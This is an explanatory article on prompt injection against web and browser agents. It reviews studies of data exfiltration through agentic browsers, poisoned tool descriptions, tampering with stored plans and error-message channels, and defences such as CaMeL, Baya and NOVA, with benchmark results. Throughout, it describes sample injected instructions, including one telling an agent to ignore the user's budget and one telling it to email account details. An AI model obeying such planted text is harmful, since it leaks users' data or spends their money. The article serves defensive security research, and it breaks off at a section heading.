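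Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the injected instruction at any depth. In 9 of the 20 trials at depth 1, the model called no tools, so it never saw the instruction. It used at least one tool in the other 11.

Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. That advice fits short tasks with simulated tools. On the web, an agent may have to open several pages to reach the one it needs, and an attacker can post on any of them. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that longer browsing tasks expose an agent to more hostile text, which stays in its history. However, they found that agents follow a single injected instruction less often when it asks for several steps.

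### What seven commercial browsers allow

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can read and do. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents, mainly to see whether an agent could carry information between sites that the browser normally keeps apart (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026).

Their test pages contained simple facts about a person called Alice. The main page said she liked cats, and a page from another site, embedded in it as advertisements often are, said she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked about Alice, it had read the embedded page. Other tests covered background tabs, typing into forms and obeying instructions on the page. In the last of these, the user asked the agent to take any actions the page specified. When an agent failed or refused, the researchers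 tried at least three times in fresh conversations.

| Browser agent | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
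| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then built a working attack that stole data through ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary of a page, instructions on that page made the agent include text from an embedded page belonging to another site and type the summary into a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice because a malicious advertisement could use it against the site that displays it.

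Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. The injections they tried were deliberately simple, and the agents often refused or asked the user to confirm. The study therefore shows what an injection could do if it succeeded, but doesn't estimate how often one would. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had refused. This matters for security because a better-worded injection might overcome a refusal, but it can't give an agent a tool it lacks.

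Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page, an especially powerful ability. In one demonstration, it followed instructions from an embedded page and changed the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could both read passwords displayed as dots.

Firefox AI Mode was the most restricted agent. When the user presses a button, it puts the page's text into a prompt and asks for a summary. Hostile text on the page can still reach the model and might distort the summary, but the agent cannot click, type or open another tab. Depending on its tools, an agent that makes one inference can therefore be nearly harmless or, like Mint Security's extension, able to empty a bank account. The University of Washington noted in a news release that Firefox's agent was the least risky of those tested and also the least capable.

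OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection. Perplexity also declined it, while Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. In a later benchmark, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agentic browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy by moving data between sites, even when nobody was attacking them.

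## What is guaranteed when the plan is fixed before any page is read

Mint Security's agents followed instructions in a stranger's comment because the model read the comment before choosing its actions. If the planner instead chooses all the actions before reading any page, injected text cannot add new ones, provided that several assumptions about the planner, the tools and the surrounding software hold.

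### Control flow and data flow

A program's control flow consists of the operations it can perform, their order and the conditions under which each one runs. Its data flow is the movement of values, such as prices and names, through those operations. The headphones program can do only two things:

- search the shop, then report that nothing matches
- search the shop, then add one product to the cart

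The shop's data determine which of these happens and which product goes into the cart, but they can't produce a third sequence. If T(P) is the set of sequences that program P can produce, and P(d) is the sequence it produces when the pages contain data d, then:

P(d) ∈ T(P) for every d

The planner settles T(P) before the program reads any page. An observation loop has no such limit beyond what its tools allow.

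In an example from Piet and colleagues, a review of $2,000 headphones contains an instruction to ignore the user's budget and buy them. A model in a loop might obey it, but the fixed program never reads the reviews.

Piet and colleagues use the term "control-flow hijacking" for an attack that makes the agent take actions outside the user's task, and compare it to running the attacker's own code. Outcome manipulation changes a value or a choice within the task, like altering one number in the memory of an otherwise intact program. A page-blind planner aims for control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted content cannot add actions or branches to the agent's program. The remaining harm can still be large, because in a program that sends money, the changed value could be the recipient.

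### From the dual-model pattern to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The controller stores untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged model only the variables' names.

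Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it at the privileged model's request. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools.

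Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model pass a category from a fixed list to the privileged model, once the controller has checked that the category is on the list. Any freer text could contain the attack. Willison called the overall solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a mistake in any new feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant will then carry out the actions the user wanted with only the address wrong, and the document will go to the attacker.

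DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting. The planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)  # must be an email address
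send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from an email, which an outsider may have written, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted. A policy can let send_email run automatically for recipients the user already trusts and require the user's approval for anyone else.

In CaMeL, the fixed program protects the control flow and the policies protect the data flow. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start approving everything. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out when they adapted CaMeL to control a whole computer. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it is hard to write one for a click at a pair of screen coordinates.

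Unlike a filter, neither design relies on a model recognising an attack. Willison argues that a filter catching 99% of injections is inadequate because attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

### The security argument

The case for fixing the program first rests on four premises:

1. The planner reads only trusted text.
2. Nothing can add an operation to the program while it runs.
3. Each operation does what the planner believes it does.
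4. If the program fails and the planner revises it, the error report contains no page content.

If the planner reads only trusted text, an attacker has no part in writing the program. If nothing can add operations later, the agent performs only those the planner wrote, and they have the intended effects if the planner understood them correctly. The same holds for every revised program if the error reports sent to the planner contain no untrusted text. Under these conditions, injected text cannot create new actions, however persuasive it is and however poorly the models resist it.

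Each premise can fail in practice.

### Poisoned documentation

A planner that sees no web pages still reads descriptions of its tools, so whoever writes those descriptions can influence the plan. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review of the field, describes malicious documentation that steers agents towards tools the attacker controls. A malicious description can also work without the agent running the tool it describes. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The agent also has a backup tool, and an attacker has added a note to that tool's description telling the agent to email the account details to a given address before any transfer. The planner adds the email to its plan and never uses the backup tool.

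Shi and colleagues tested such attacks on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. When they poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones agents rarely used, the attack succeeded in 10.31% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the planner. The rate rose to 19.59% when they poisoned four of the most frequently used tools and added a poisoned imitation of the tool they wanted the agent to call. The larger GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because it understood and followed the planted instructions better.

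Their defence uses a model to check each proposed call without access to any tool descriptions. If a call looks out of place, the software runs the planner again with that tool's description separated from the others. This reduced the success rate of the original attack on GPT-4o-mini to zero, and of an attack optimised against the defence to 2.06%. The agents in these tests planned one step at a time, so the rates may differ for a planner that writes a whole program at once, although both kinds of planner read the descriptions.

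In the threat model with an honest site and a hostile commenter, the commenter can't edit the site's documentation. But few sites publish documentation good enough for a planner, so a developer might have a model explore the live site and write it. Piet and colleagues warn that this model would read comments and reviews. An instruction planted there could make it write a get_reviews operation that also sends data to the attacker, which would compromise every later program that used the operation. They recommend generating the documentation from the site's source code or from test accounts without third-party content, checking automatically that each operation makes only the requests it declares, and having a person review the result.

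### Tampering with a stored plan

An attacker can also change a plan after the planner has written it. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) call this plan injection in *Context manipulation attacks*. They tested it on two open-source browser agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. In Browser-use, a single model picks the next step from the user's goal and a stored history. In Agent-E, a planner writes a list of steps, passes them to a second model and reviews the list after each step.

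The attacker in this study could not change the user's request or any web page, but could write to the agent's stored history or plan. The paper suggests that an attacker could get this access through unprotected files on the user's computer, a cloud service that stores the agent's memory, or a malicious browser extension. A person posting a comment would not normally have such access.

The main test used 45 web tasks, and the attacker's goal was to send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, attacks through web pages and through stored plans both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Marking page content as data and adding safety rules to the agents' instructions sharply reduced the success of page injections against Agent-E, but the best attacks on stored content still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use.

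Those attacks connected the user's task to the theft through a plausible middle step. For a user looking for a recipe, the altered plan might add a search for restaurants that serve the dish, then look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker's site. Steps that merely related to the user's topic succeeded in 20.6% of attempts on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use. In a separate test on Agent-E, success with topic-related steps also depended on the attacker's goal:

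| Attacker's goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the agent express a chosen opinion | 94.7% |
| Make it promote a product | 78.7% |
| Make it send private data | 35.6% |
| Make it give a false factual answer | 18.7% |

In both agents, a model still decided what to do next and could reject a suspicious step, so these figures don't measure attacks on compiled programs. An interpreter would run an altered program without checking for suspicious steps. Anyone who stores compiled programs for reuse, as Piet and colleagues suggest, therefore has to protect them from tampering, for example with a cryptographic signature that the interpreter checks before each run.

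Stored text can also reach the planner without anyone breaking into the system. If an agent saves notes from one task and its planner reads them at the start of the next, the planner's prompt may include a comment from a page the agent read earlier. Patlan and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. Attackers planted instructions in a shared history, and these later redirected other users' cryptocurrency payments.

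### Programs that run a model's output

A program can have fixed text and still allow unlimited actions:

```
advice = quarantined_model("What should the agent do next?", page)
exec(advice)   # runs whatever code the model returned
```

The planner wrote both lines before seeing the page, but the second can execute whatever the page's text leads the model to write. A program that hands page text to another agent with its own tools has the same problem. Piet and colleagues point out that unrestricted programs of this kind recreate the observation loop. Their proposed interpreter disables exec and similar commands, gives quarantined models no tools, and checks that each answer has the declared type before storing it in a variable.

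Other designs let the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, with separate software approving or refusing each call. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examines when this is safe, using proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. Let D be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart by watching an agent's outgoing calls. The agent is secure in Dongol's sense if:

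D(agent) ⊆ D(reference)

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. The plan never fetches anything, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and any leak comes from the injection. Software can prevent the leak by removing the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol proves that this works for any plan if the software permanently removes every tool an injection could use by the time of the first untrusted read. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers one tool call and that when the model follows an injected instruction doesn't depend on the private data.

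Removing the tools later isn't enough. If the agent reads the hostile email, then the account number, and only then loses the tool, it can leak the number before the tool is removed. If it loses the tool between the two reads, it can still leak private data beforehand that it already held from an earlier session.

The protection also limits useful work, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. An agent that can do nothing counts as secure under this definition. The definition also concerns which values an attacker can distinguish, not how much they learn at once. If the normal task lets anyone test one guess at a secret, an agent can satisfy the definition even when an injection makes it reveal the whole secret. Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that deletes a file. They also assume an honest tool description and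 a correct planner.

### Clicks and typed operations

A fixed program of clicks can satisfy control-flow integrity and still do something the user never asked for, because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen. When NOVA's quarantined model searches a screenshot for a button, it may return the position of an advertisement that imitates the button. The program then clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site, even though the attacker has added no operation to the program. Deceptive content can also make a program take the branch the attacker prefers, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

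A typed website API avoids this problem. Baya, the system by Chow and colleagues, describes every operation's inputs, outputs, preconditions, effects on the site and possible errors. Some operations drive a browser internally, but they use developer-written code to find the buttons rather than having a model choose them from the live page.

Descriptions can mislead a planner even when there is no attacker. Two of the test sites run on the same shop software, but one treats a shirt's size as an option on a product, while the other treats each size as a separate product with its own stock code. A program that follows the wrong convention may fail or select the wrong item. Piet and colleagues also warn against operations that do too much, such as a checkout whose description doesn't mention that it chooses the delivery and payment methods, so the planner can't account for those choices.

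### Error messages

When a program fails, the easiest way to repair it is to show the planner what went wrong. Suppose a seller puts an instruction to export the user's address book in a product's name. The program tries to add the product to the cart, and the shop returns an error message that includes the name. If the agent's software passes this message to the planner, the planner reads the attacker's instruction just before it writes a new program.

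Switching to an observation loop after a failure would expose the planner even more, and an attacker who could make programs fail could trigger the switch deliberately. Piet and colleagues suggest three alternatives. The agent can stop and report the problem to the user. The planner can try again with only a standard error code and any clarification from the user. If the task needs a loop, the agent can ask for permission to use one and run it with reduced powers, such as read-only access.

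### How Baya works

Chow and colleagues designed Baya to meet these conditions on real web software. They wrote a typed API for each test site by hand before any user gave Baya a task, so no model had to explore pages full of third-party text.

When a task arrives, a coding agent writes a Python program for it. The agent can read the task, the API documentation and the files in its own working directory. It has no network access or passwords, and the operating system enforces these limits. GitLab, one of the test sites, has 1,028 operations, too many to load at once, so the agent searches a short catalogue and then opens the full descriptions of the operations it needs.

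The agent also writes tests that replace the website with mock responses. The tests check that the program works when the site responds normally and that it stops with a clear error when a response is missing a field or reports a failure. A separate process, which has the user's login but can't change the program, then runs the program on the live site.

Mocked tests can't reveal facts that the documentation leaves out. In one example from the paper, the documentation describes the quantity as optional when adding clothes to a wishlist, but the live site rejects requests without it, so the program passes its tests and then fails when run live. The planner then receives the old program and a restricted error message, and adds the quantity. It can revise a program at most three times.

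An error message may name an invalid or missing field, report a login failure or give the number of results. It must not contain a product description, a username or any other content from the site. It also must not repeat values that the program sent, because the program may have copied them from a page.

Even restricted error messages let an attacker influence the planner a little. If every failure produced one of 16 codes, an attacker who could choose a sequence of up to three codes would have 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,369 possible signals, or about 12 bits. That is too little to spell out an instruction, but it could affect which repair the planner tries. The larger risk is that an operation breaks the rule and repeats a visitor's text in its error message. Chow and colleagues place this outside their threat model, so the guarantee depends on the API's developers having checked the error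 messages of every operation.

Baya's programs can call a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to judge whether a review is negative. Only 13 of the 627 generated programs contained such a call, and 11 of those made it when they ran. In the other 616 runs, no model read any page content. Baya completed more ordinary tasks than two ReAct agents in the same study, though it took several times as long.

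### What the WASP results add

Chow and colleagues used WASP to test Baya's security on GitLab and Postmill, a discussion forum. They combined 21 attack templates with two user tasks and two ways of presenting the injected text, which gave 84 attacks, 48 on GitLab and 36 on Postmill. Of the two ReAct agents, one used only the browser and the other could also use Baya's API and documentation.

The headline attack success rates are 0% for Baya, 16.2% for the ReAct agent with the API and 25.5% for the one without it. These are averages of intermediate attack success rates, which count an attack as soon as the agent takes any step towards the attacker's goal. The averages combine six results for each agent:

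| Model and site | Baya | ReAct with browser and API | ReAct with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Postmill | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GitLab | 0% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Postmill | 0% | 52.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GitLab | 0% | 2.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Postmill | 0% | 36.1% | 50.0% |

End-to-end success, which requires the attacker to achieve the whole goal, was far rarer. It was zero for both ReAct agents in every combination except DeepSeek on Postmill, where the agent with the API completed 5.6% of the attacks, or about two out of 36. The ReAct agents often started to follow injected instructions but almost never finished, so the 16.2% and 25.5% measure how often injected text influenced the agents and greatly overstate how often attackers in this test succeeded.

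The results show that a typed API isn't enough by itself. The ReAct agent with the API had the same documentation as Baya, but with Gemini on Postmill it took a step towards the attacker's goal in more than half of the attacks. The difference is that its model chose actions after reading the posts.

Baya's own result of zero successful attacks adds much less to the argument. Its planner never receives the posts that contain the attacks, so the result must be zero if the four premises hold. The test mainly checks that the implementation has no obvious leak. Even if the 84 attacks were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 3.5%, since 0.965^84 ≈ 0.05. They aren't independent, because they come from only 21 templates.

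None of the 84 attacks succeeded against the ReAct agent with Claude and the API either, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from Baya. That result depends on how Claude responded to these particular texts, and a different wording might succeed. Dongol notes that benchmarks can't show that no attack succeeds, and cites a study in which attackers who adapted to their targets bypassed twelve recent defences.

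WASP also tests Baya against the kind of attack its design resists best. It plants instructions only where ordinary users can post, so it doesn't test poisoned documentation or altered programs. Its attacks also weren't written to reach a planner through error messages. A more demanding test would put hostile text in product names that the site repeats in its error messages, or in the pages a model uses to generate the API.

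## How much web work can be planned in advance

The most serious practical objection to writing the whole program in advance is that the planner must choose what to click without seeing the page. It can write "click the price filter", but the shop may not have one, or the filter may be inside a menu or covered by a cookie banner. Each click may also bring up new controls, so the plan for the tenth screen depends on predictions about the first nine. Even the starting page may be unknown, since a one-sentence request rarely mentions which page is open.

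The number of possible outcomes also multiplies with each action. If each action could lead to any of three screens, ten actions could produce 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, too many to plan for one by one. This is why agents that operate a screen usually check it again after every action.

Developers can answer the objection by replacing clicks with operations whose effects are known in advance, or by keeping the clicks and having the planner write branches for the screens it predicts.

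### Typed website APIs and the WebArena annotation

With a typed website API, the agent rarely has to guess which screens a site will show, because the code behind each operation handles them. A search operation, for example, can page through the results itself. The length of the program then depends on the logic of the task rather than the number of screens the site could show.

Piet and colleagues labelled the tasks in WebArena by hand to estimate how many suit this approach. For each task, the annotators assumed that the site had a complete, typed and trusted API, then judged whether someone could write the program in advance from only the user's request and the API's documentation.

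| Site | Tasks | No model needed at run time | Quarantined model needed | Replanning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 (91%) | 0 |
| Discussion forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 (18%) | 0 |
| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 (21%) | 0 |
| GitLab | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 (9%) | 0 |
| Shop management | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 (18%) | 0 |
| Total | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) | 0 |

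The total is higher than WebArena's 812 tasks, probably because a task that spans two sites counts once for each.

The tasks that need a quarantined model involve interpreting text or making a judgement. One is to find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots, but sellers describe the number of slots in too many ways for ordinary code to compare them. Another is to delete negative reviews. The program can fetch the reviews, have a quarantined model classify each one, and delete those classified as negative. A misleading review could change what the program deletes, but the sequence of operations is known from the start.

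These figures are human judgements about feasibility, and no agent attempted the tasks. One annotator first labelled each site's tasks, then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed, so there is no measure of how often independent annotators would have disagreed. The zero in the last column also reflects WebArena's choice of tasks, which are short, self-contained goals with results a script can check. Real users may more often ask for things that depend on what the agent finds.

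The assumption of a complete API matters more. The forum's real API has 16 operations and supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. Chow and colleagues found that it has no operation for voting. GitLab's API is much larger but still can't generate an RSS token, a key that gives access to a private news feed. The shop's search API needs a product's exact title, so it can't handle a request to reorder "the makeup removal kit I bought in summer 2022", although the site's search box can. Piet and colleagues therefore treat full compatibility as an upper bound and regard the missing interfaces as the main obstacle.

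### Baya's task success

Chow and colleagues filled these gaps by hand for four of the sites. They inspected each site's server software and documentation, corrected the descriptions, and wrote browser scripts for functions that the API lacked. They then tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, an audited revision of the benchmark. They compared it with the same two kinds of ReAct agent as in their security test, and also gave the one with API access Baya's site-specific advice.

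| Model and site | Baya | ReAct with browser and API | ReAct with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 92.9% | 77.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop | 71.3% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop management | 81.3% | 64.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forum | 84.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GitLab | 85.1% | 75.3% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, shop | 74.3% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
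| Gemini 3.5 Flash, shop management | 70.7% | 86.0% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, forum | 86.8% | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GitLab | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, shop | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, shop management | 78.7% | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, forum | 83.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |

Averaged over the three models, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for ReAct with the API and 55.1% for ReAct without it. Much of Baya's lead over ReAct with the API comes from the forum, where both ReAct agents did poorly with every model. On the other three sites combined, Baya is still well ahead of ReAct with the API when both use Claude, at about 81% to 64%. The two are level at about 77% with Gemini, and ReAct is ahead with GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 76% to 71%.

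ReAct with the API beat Baya in three of the twelve combinations, all on the shop or its management site. Chow and colleagues explain that some jobs take fewer steps on the page than through the API. A customer can reorder an item by opening the order history and pressing "Reorder". Baya's program has to look up the customer's ID, find the right order, create a cart, add the item, supply shipping and billing details, and submit the order. Any of these calls can fail. A dedicated reorder operation would remove the difference, so these results reflect the API's level of detail more than the effect of planning ahead.

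Baya did better on tasks that needed a precise query. One task was to find a customer's number of completed orders and total spending over four months. ReAct filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer, and reported someone else's figures without detecting the error. Baya's program included all three conditions, and its tests checked the query before it ran.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead. Both API agents had the same documentation, but Baya ran inside coding tools such as Claude Code and could test and revise its programs, while the ReAct agents called the models directly and were limited to 30 steps. On the ordinary tasks in WASP, which used only two user goals per site, Baya with Claude completed 61.1% of the forum runs, while ReAct with the API completed 91.7%.

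The plan's format also made a large difference. An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in JSON, a structured data format, listing the API calls, their order and how each used earlier results. A fixed engine carried out the plan and could filter, repeat and branch. Switching to Python programs raised the success rate with every model on every site, by between 1 and 39 percentage points. With Claude, the average over the four sites rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. Claude's gains were largest on the two shop sites, where tasks often involve combining many pages of records or building complicated requests. The planner sees no page content in either version, so the improvement didn't require showing it any.

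All these results depend on APIs that people wrote for four known sites, paying attention to the functions the benchmark's tasks needed. An agent on an unfamiliar shopping site would have no comparable API.

### Where WebMCP stands

Website operators could do some of this work themselves by publishing operations for agents. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets a page's code register each operation as a tool with a name, a description and an input schema. When an agent calls the tool, the browser runs it inside the page with the user's login. Developers can also turn an HTML form into a tool by adding annotations, according to Google's documentation (2026).

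WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome has offered it since version 149 through an origin trial, in which websites sign up to use an unfinished feature. According to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the trial is due to end with version 156, and release is estimated for version 157. The unofficial guide *WebMCP*, which checked support on November 5, 2026, also lists a trial in Edge, support in the ChatGPT desktop app and an experimental version in Brave. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft and isn't on the path to becoming a formal web standard. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) notes that WebMCP's basic functions changed several times during the year.

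Browser makers disagree about the proposal. Farolino, who works on it at Google, wrote that Google and Microsoft had found it far better for users than having an AI operate the page. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Apple's Safari team formally opposed it in June 2026. The team wants sites to improve their HTML and accessibility labels instead, which would also help people who use screen readers. According to hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team also objects that agents would choose tools from descriptions nobody can verify. A planner that never sees the page would depend on those descriptions even more than an observation-loop agent does.

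WebMCP also lacks some of what a page-blind planner needs. An agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that each tool works only on the page that provides it, while that page is open. A shop might offer its search tool on the home page and its payment tool only at checkout. A planner that writes the whole program first would need someone to collect both descriptions in advance. It would also need a description of what each tool returns. The example in the unofficial guide specifies the structure of the input but returns plain text, which wouldn't be enough for a program that compares prices.

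An observation loop that calls WebMCP tools still exposes the model to untrusted text. Google (2026) warns agent developers that a tool's output may contain injected instructions. The loop would have the same weakness as the ReAct agent with Baya's API, which often started to follow instructions in forum posts.

### Branching plans over the screen

NOVA still works by clicking through web pages and needs no API for each site. Foerster and colleagues argue that although a computer can show an unlimited number of screens, the likely ones at each step are predictable. A website may show a cookie banner, ask for a login or open on the wrong page, and a planner can write a response to each before seeing any page.

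The name stands for Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action. Each part of the plan first has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A check called verify_hypothesis then compares the description with a condition the planner wrote, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The software uses the answer to select a branch, and only then clicks or types. In simplified form, a plan for the headphones task might begin like this:

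```
screen = describe_screen("Is anything covering the page?")
if verify_hypothesis(screen, "a cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("button that rejects cookies"))

screen = describe_screen("Which page is open?")
if not verify_hypothesis(screen, "the shop's search box is visible"):
    open_page(shop_address)

click(find("search box"))
type("noise cancelling headphones")
```

The search box's position isn't available during planning, but `find` returns it when the plan runs. Both branches lead back to the main path, which limits how many branches the plan needs. If each of ten steps has two possible problems, and the plan can fix each one and continue, it needs about 20 extra branches instead of tens of thousands. The plan can still fail if something happens that it doesn't cover.

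The developers based this method on a study of successful plans, which tended to gather information and check assumptions before acting. They put common routines into the planner's instructions, including how to dismiss cookie banners, check whether a browser is open and recover from a failed click. The planner can then work mainly on what is specific to the task.

The resulting plans are much larger than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where tools have typed inputs and outputs:

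| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Screen plans without NOVA's method | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a NOVA plan is fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. In AgentDojo, 79.4% of the branches depend only on values inside the plan, so the planner can work out the cases in advance. When an agent works through a screen, almost every action needs its own check.

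Foerster and colleagues compared NOVA with the unstructured plans on 60 OSWorld tasks. NOVA solved 58.3% of the tasks in at least one of three independent attempts (pass@3), while the unstructured plans solved 18.3%. On a single attempt, the figures were 41.7% and 6.7%. Unstructured plans usually skipped the checks, so one mistake led to another, and they succeeded mainly on short tasks such as changing a font size. NOVA also gave the planner much more detailed instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new check.

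These 60 tasks appear to be the ones that an ordinary loop had already solved with the same small vision model, since their number matches that agent's score. Results on them show how much of the loop's success NOVA retained, but overstate how often NOVA succeeds in general. On all 339 OSWorld tasks with automatic scoring, NOVA's pass@3 was 22.7%. Pass@3 also reflects practical use only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, and a user can't safely try a purchase three times.

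Unlike Baya, NOVA can start on a site that nobody has prepared. But it relies on a vision model to find the right button and describe the screen correctly, and a deceptive page can exploit that reliance.

### Tasks that need a loop

Some requests can't become a fixed program because the instructions are in content the agent hasn't read yet. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find an email from their boss and follow its instructions. The email might call for a meeting, a refund or a new web page. A planner could write branches for a few likely requests, but it can't cover everything a boss might ask for. Better APIs wouldn't help, because the planner doesn't know which operations the task requires until the email is read.

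A page-blind agent can still fetch the email and show it to the user, who then decides what to ask for next. The new instructions come from the user, so the planner can write a second program without reading the email. This takes more of the user's time, but if a model obeyed the email directly, anyone who could imitate the boss could control the agent.

A loop also suits tasks that require exploration, where the agent has to learn something from the site before it can tell what to do. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to reach the natural products section of drugs.com, but no button leads there directly. A planner can write the route in advance only if it already knows the site. For searches that might fail, Piet and colleagues suggest writing several programs with different search terms, running them all and choosing the best result. This is safe only if repeating the operations does no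 harm, so it would suit looking up a project but not ordering headphones.

On sites that change often, each redesign can break the scripts behind a typed API. NOVA's vision model can find a button that has moved, but the plan may fail if it doesn't cover a step that the site has added. An observation-loop agent can adjust to both changes as it runs.

Workflows across many sites need more preparation, because a single site without an API can stop the whole program. The order of the steps may still be predictable. One WebArena task involves creating a GitLab repository from a filmography on Wikipedia, and Piet and colleagues judged that a fixed program could do it if both sites had complete APIs. It is unknown whether such programs work in practice, because Baya's evaluation left out all 31 tasks that involved more than one site.

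## How page content can still mislead a fixed plan

A program written in advance still takes values from the page. The headphones program reads prices, ratings and stock codes, and NOVA's plans depend on a vision model's description of the screen. Anyone who can change those values can change what the agent does within its plan.

Unlike control-flow hijacking, outcome manipulation keeps the agent on the user's task. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller's injected text makes the model buy a copy from a less reputable brand.

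Branch steering is a form of outcome manipulation in which an attacker deceives the model that reports what is on the screen, so that the plan takes the branch the attacker prefers. The deceptive content doesn't need to contain an instruction, since a picture that looks like a button may be enough.

Ordinary false content would deceive a person or a conventional program too. Piet and colleagues exclude it from their threat model because it doesn't exploit the agent. The headphones task shows how the four differ:

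| Type of harm | Example | Does fixing the plan first prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow hijacking | A review makes the agent export the user's address book | Yes, if the planner and tools are sound |
| Outcome manipulation | Text in a listing makes a quarantined model report a false battery life | No |
| Branch steering | An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the plan clicks it | No |
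| Ordinary false content | A seller buys five-star ratings for a poor product | No |

### Three cases near the borders

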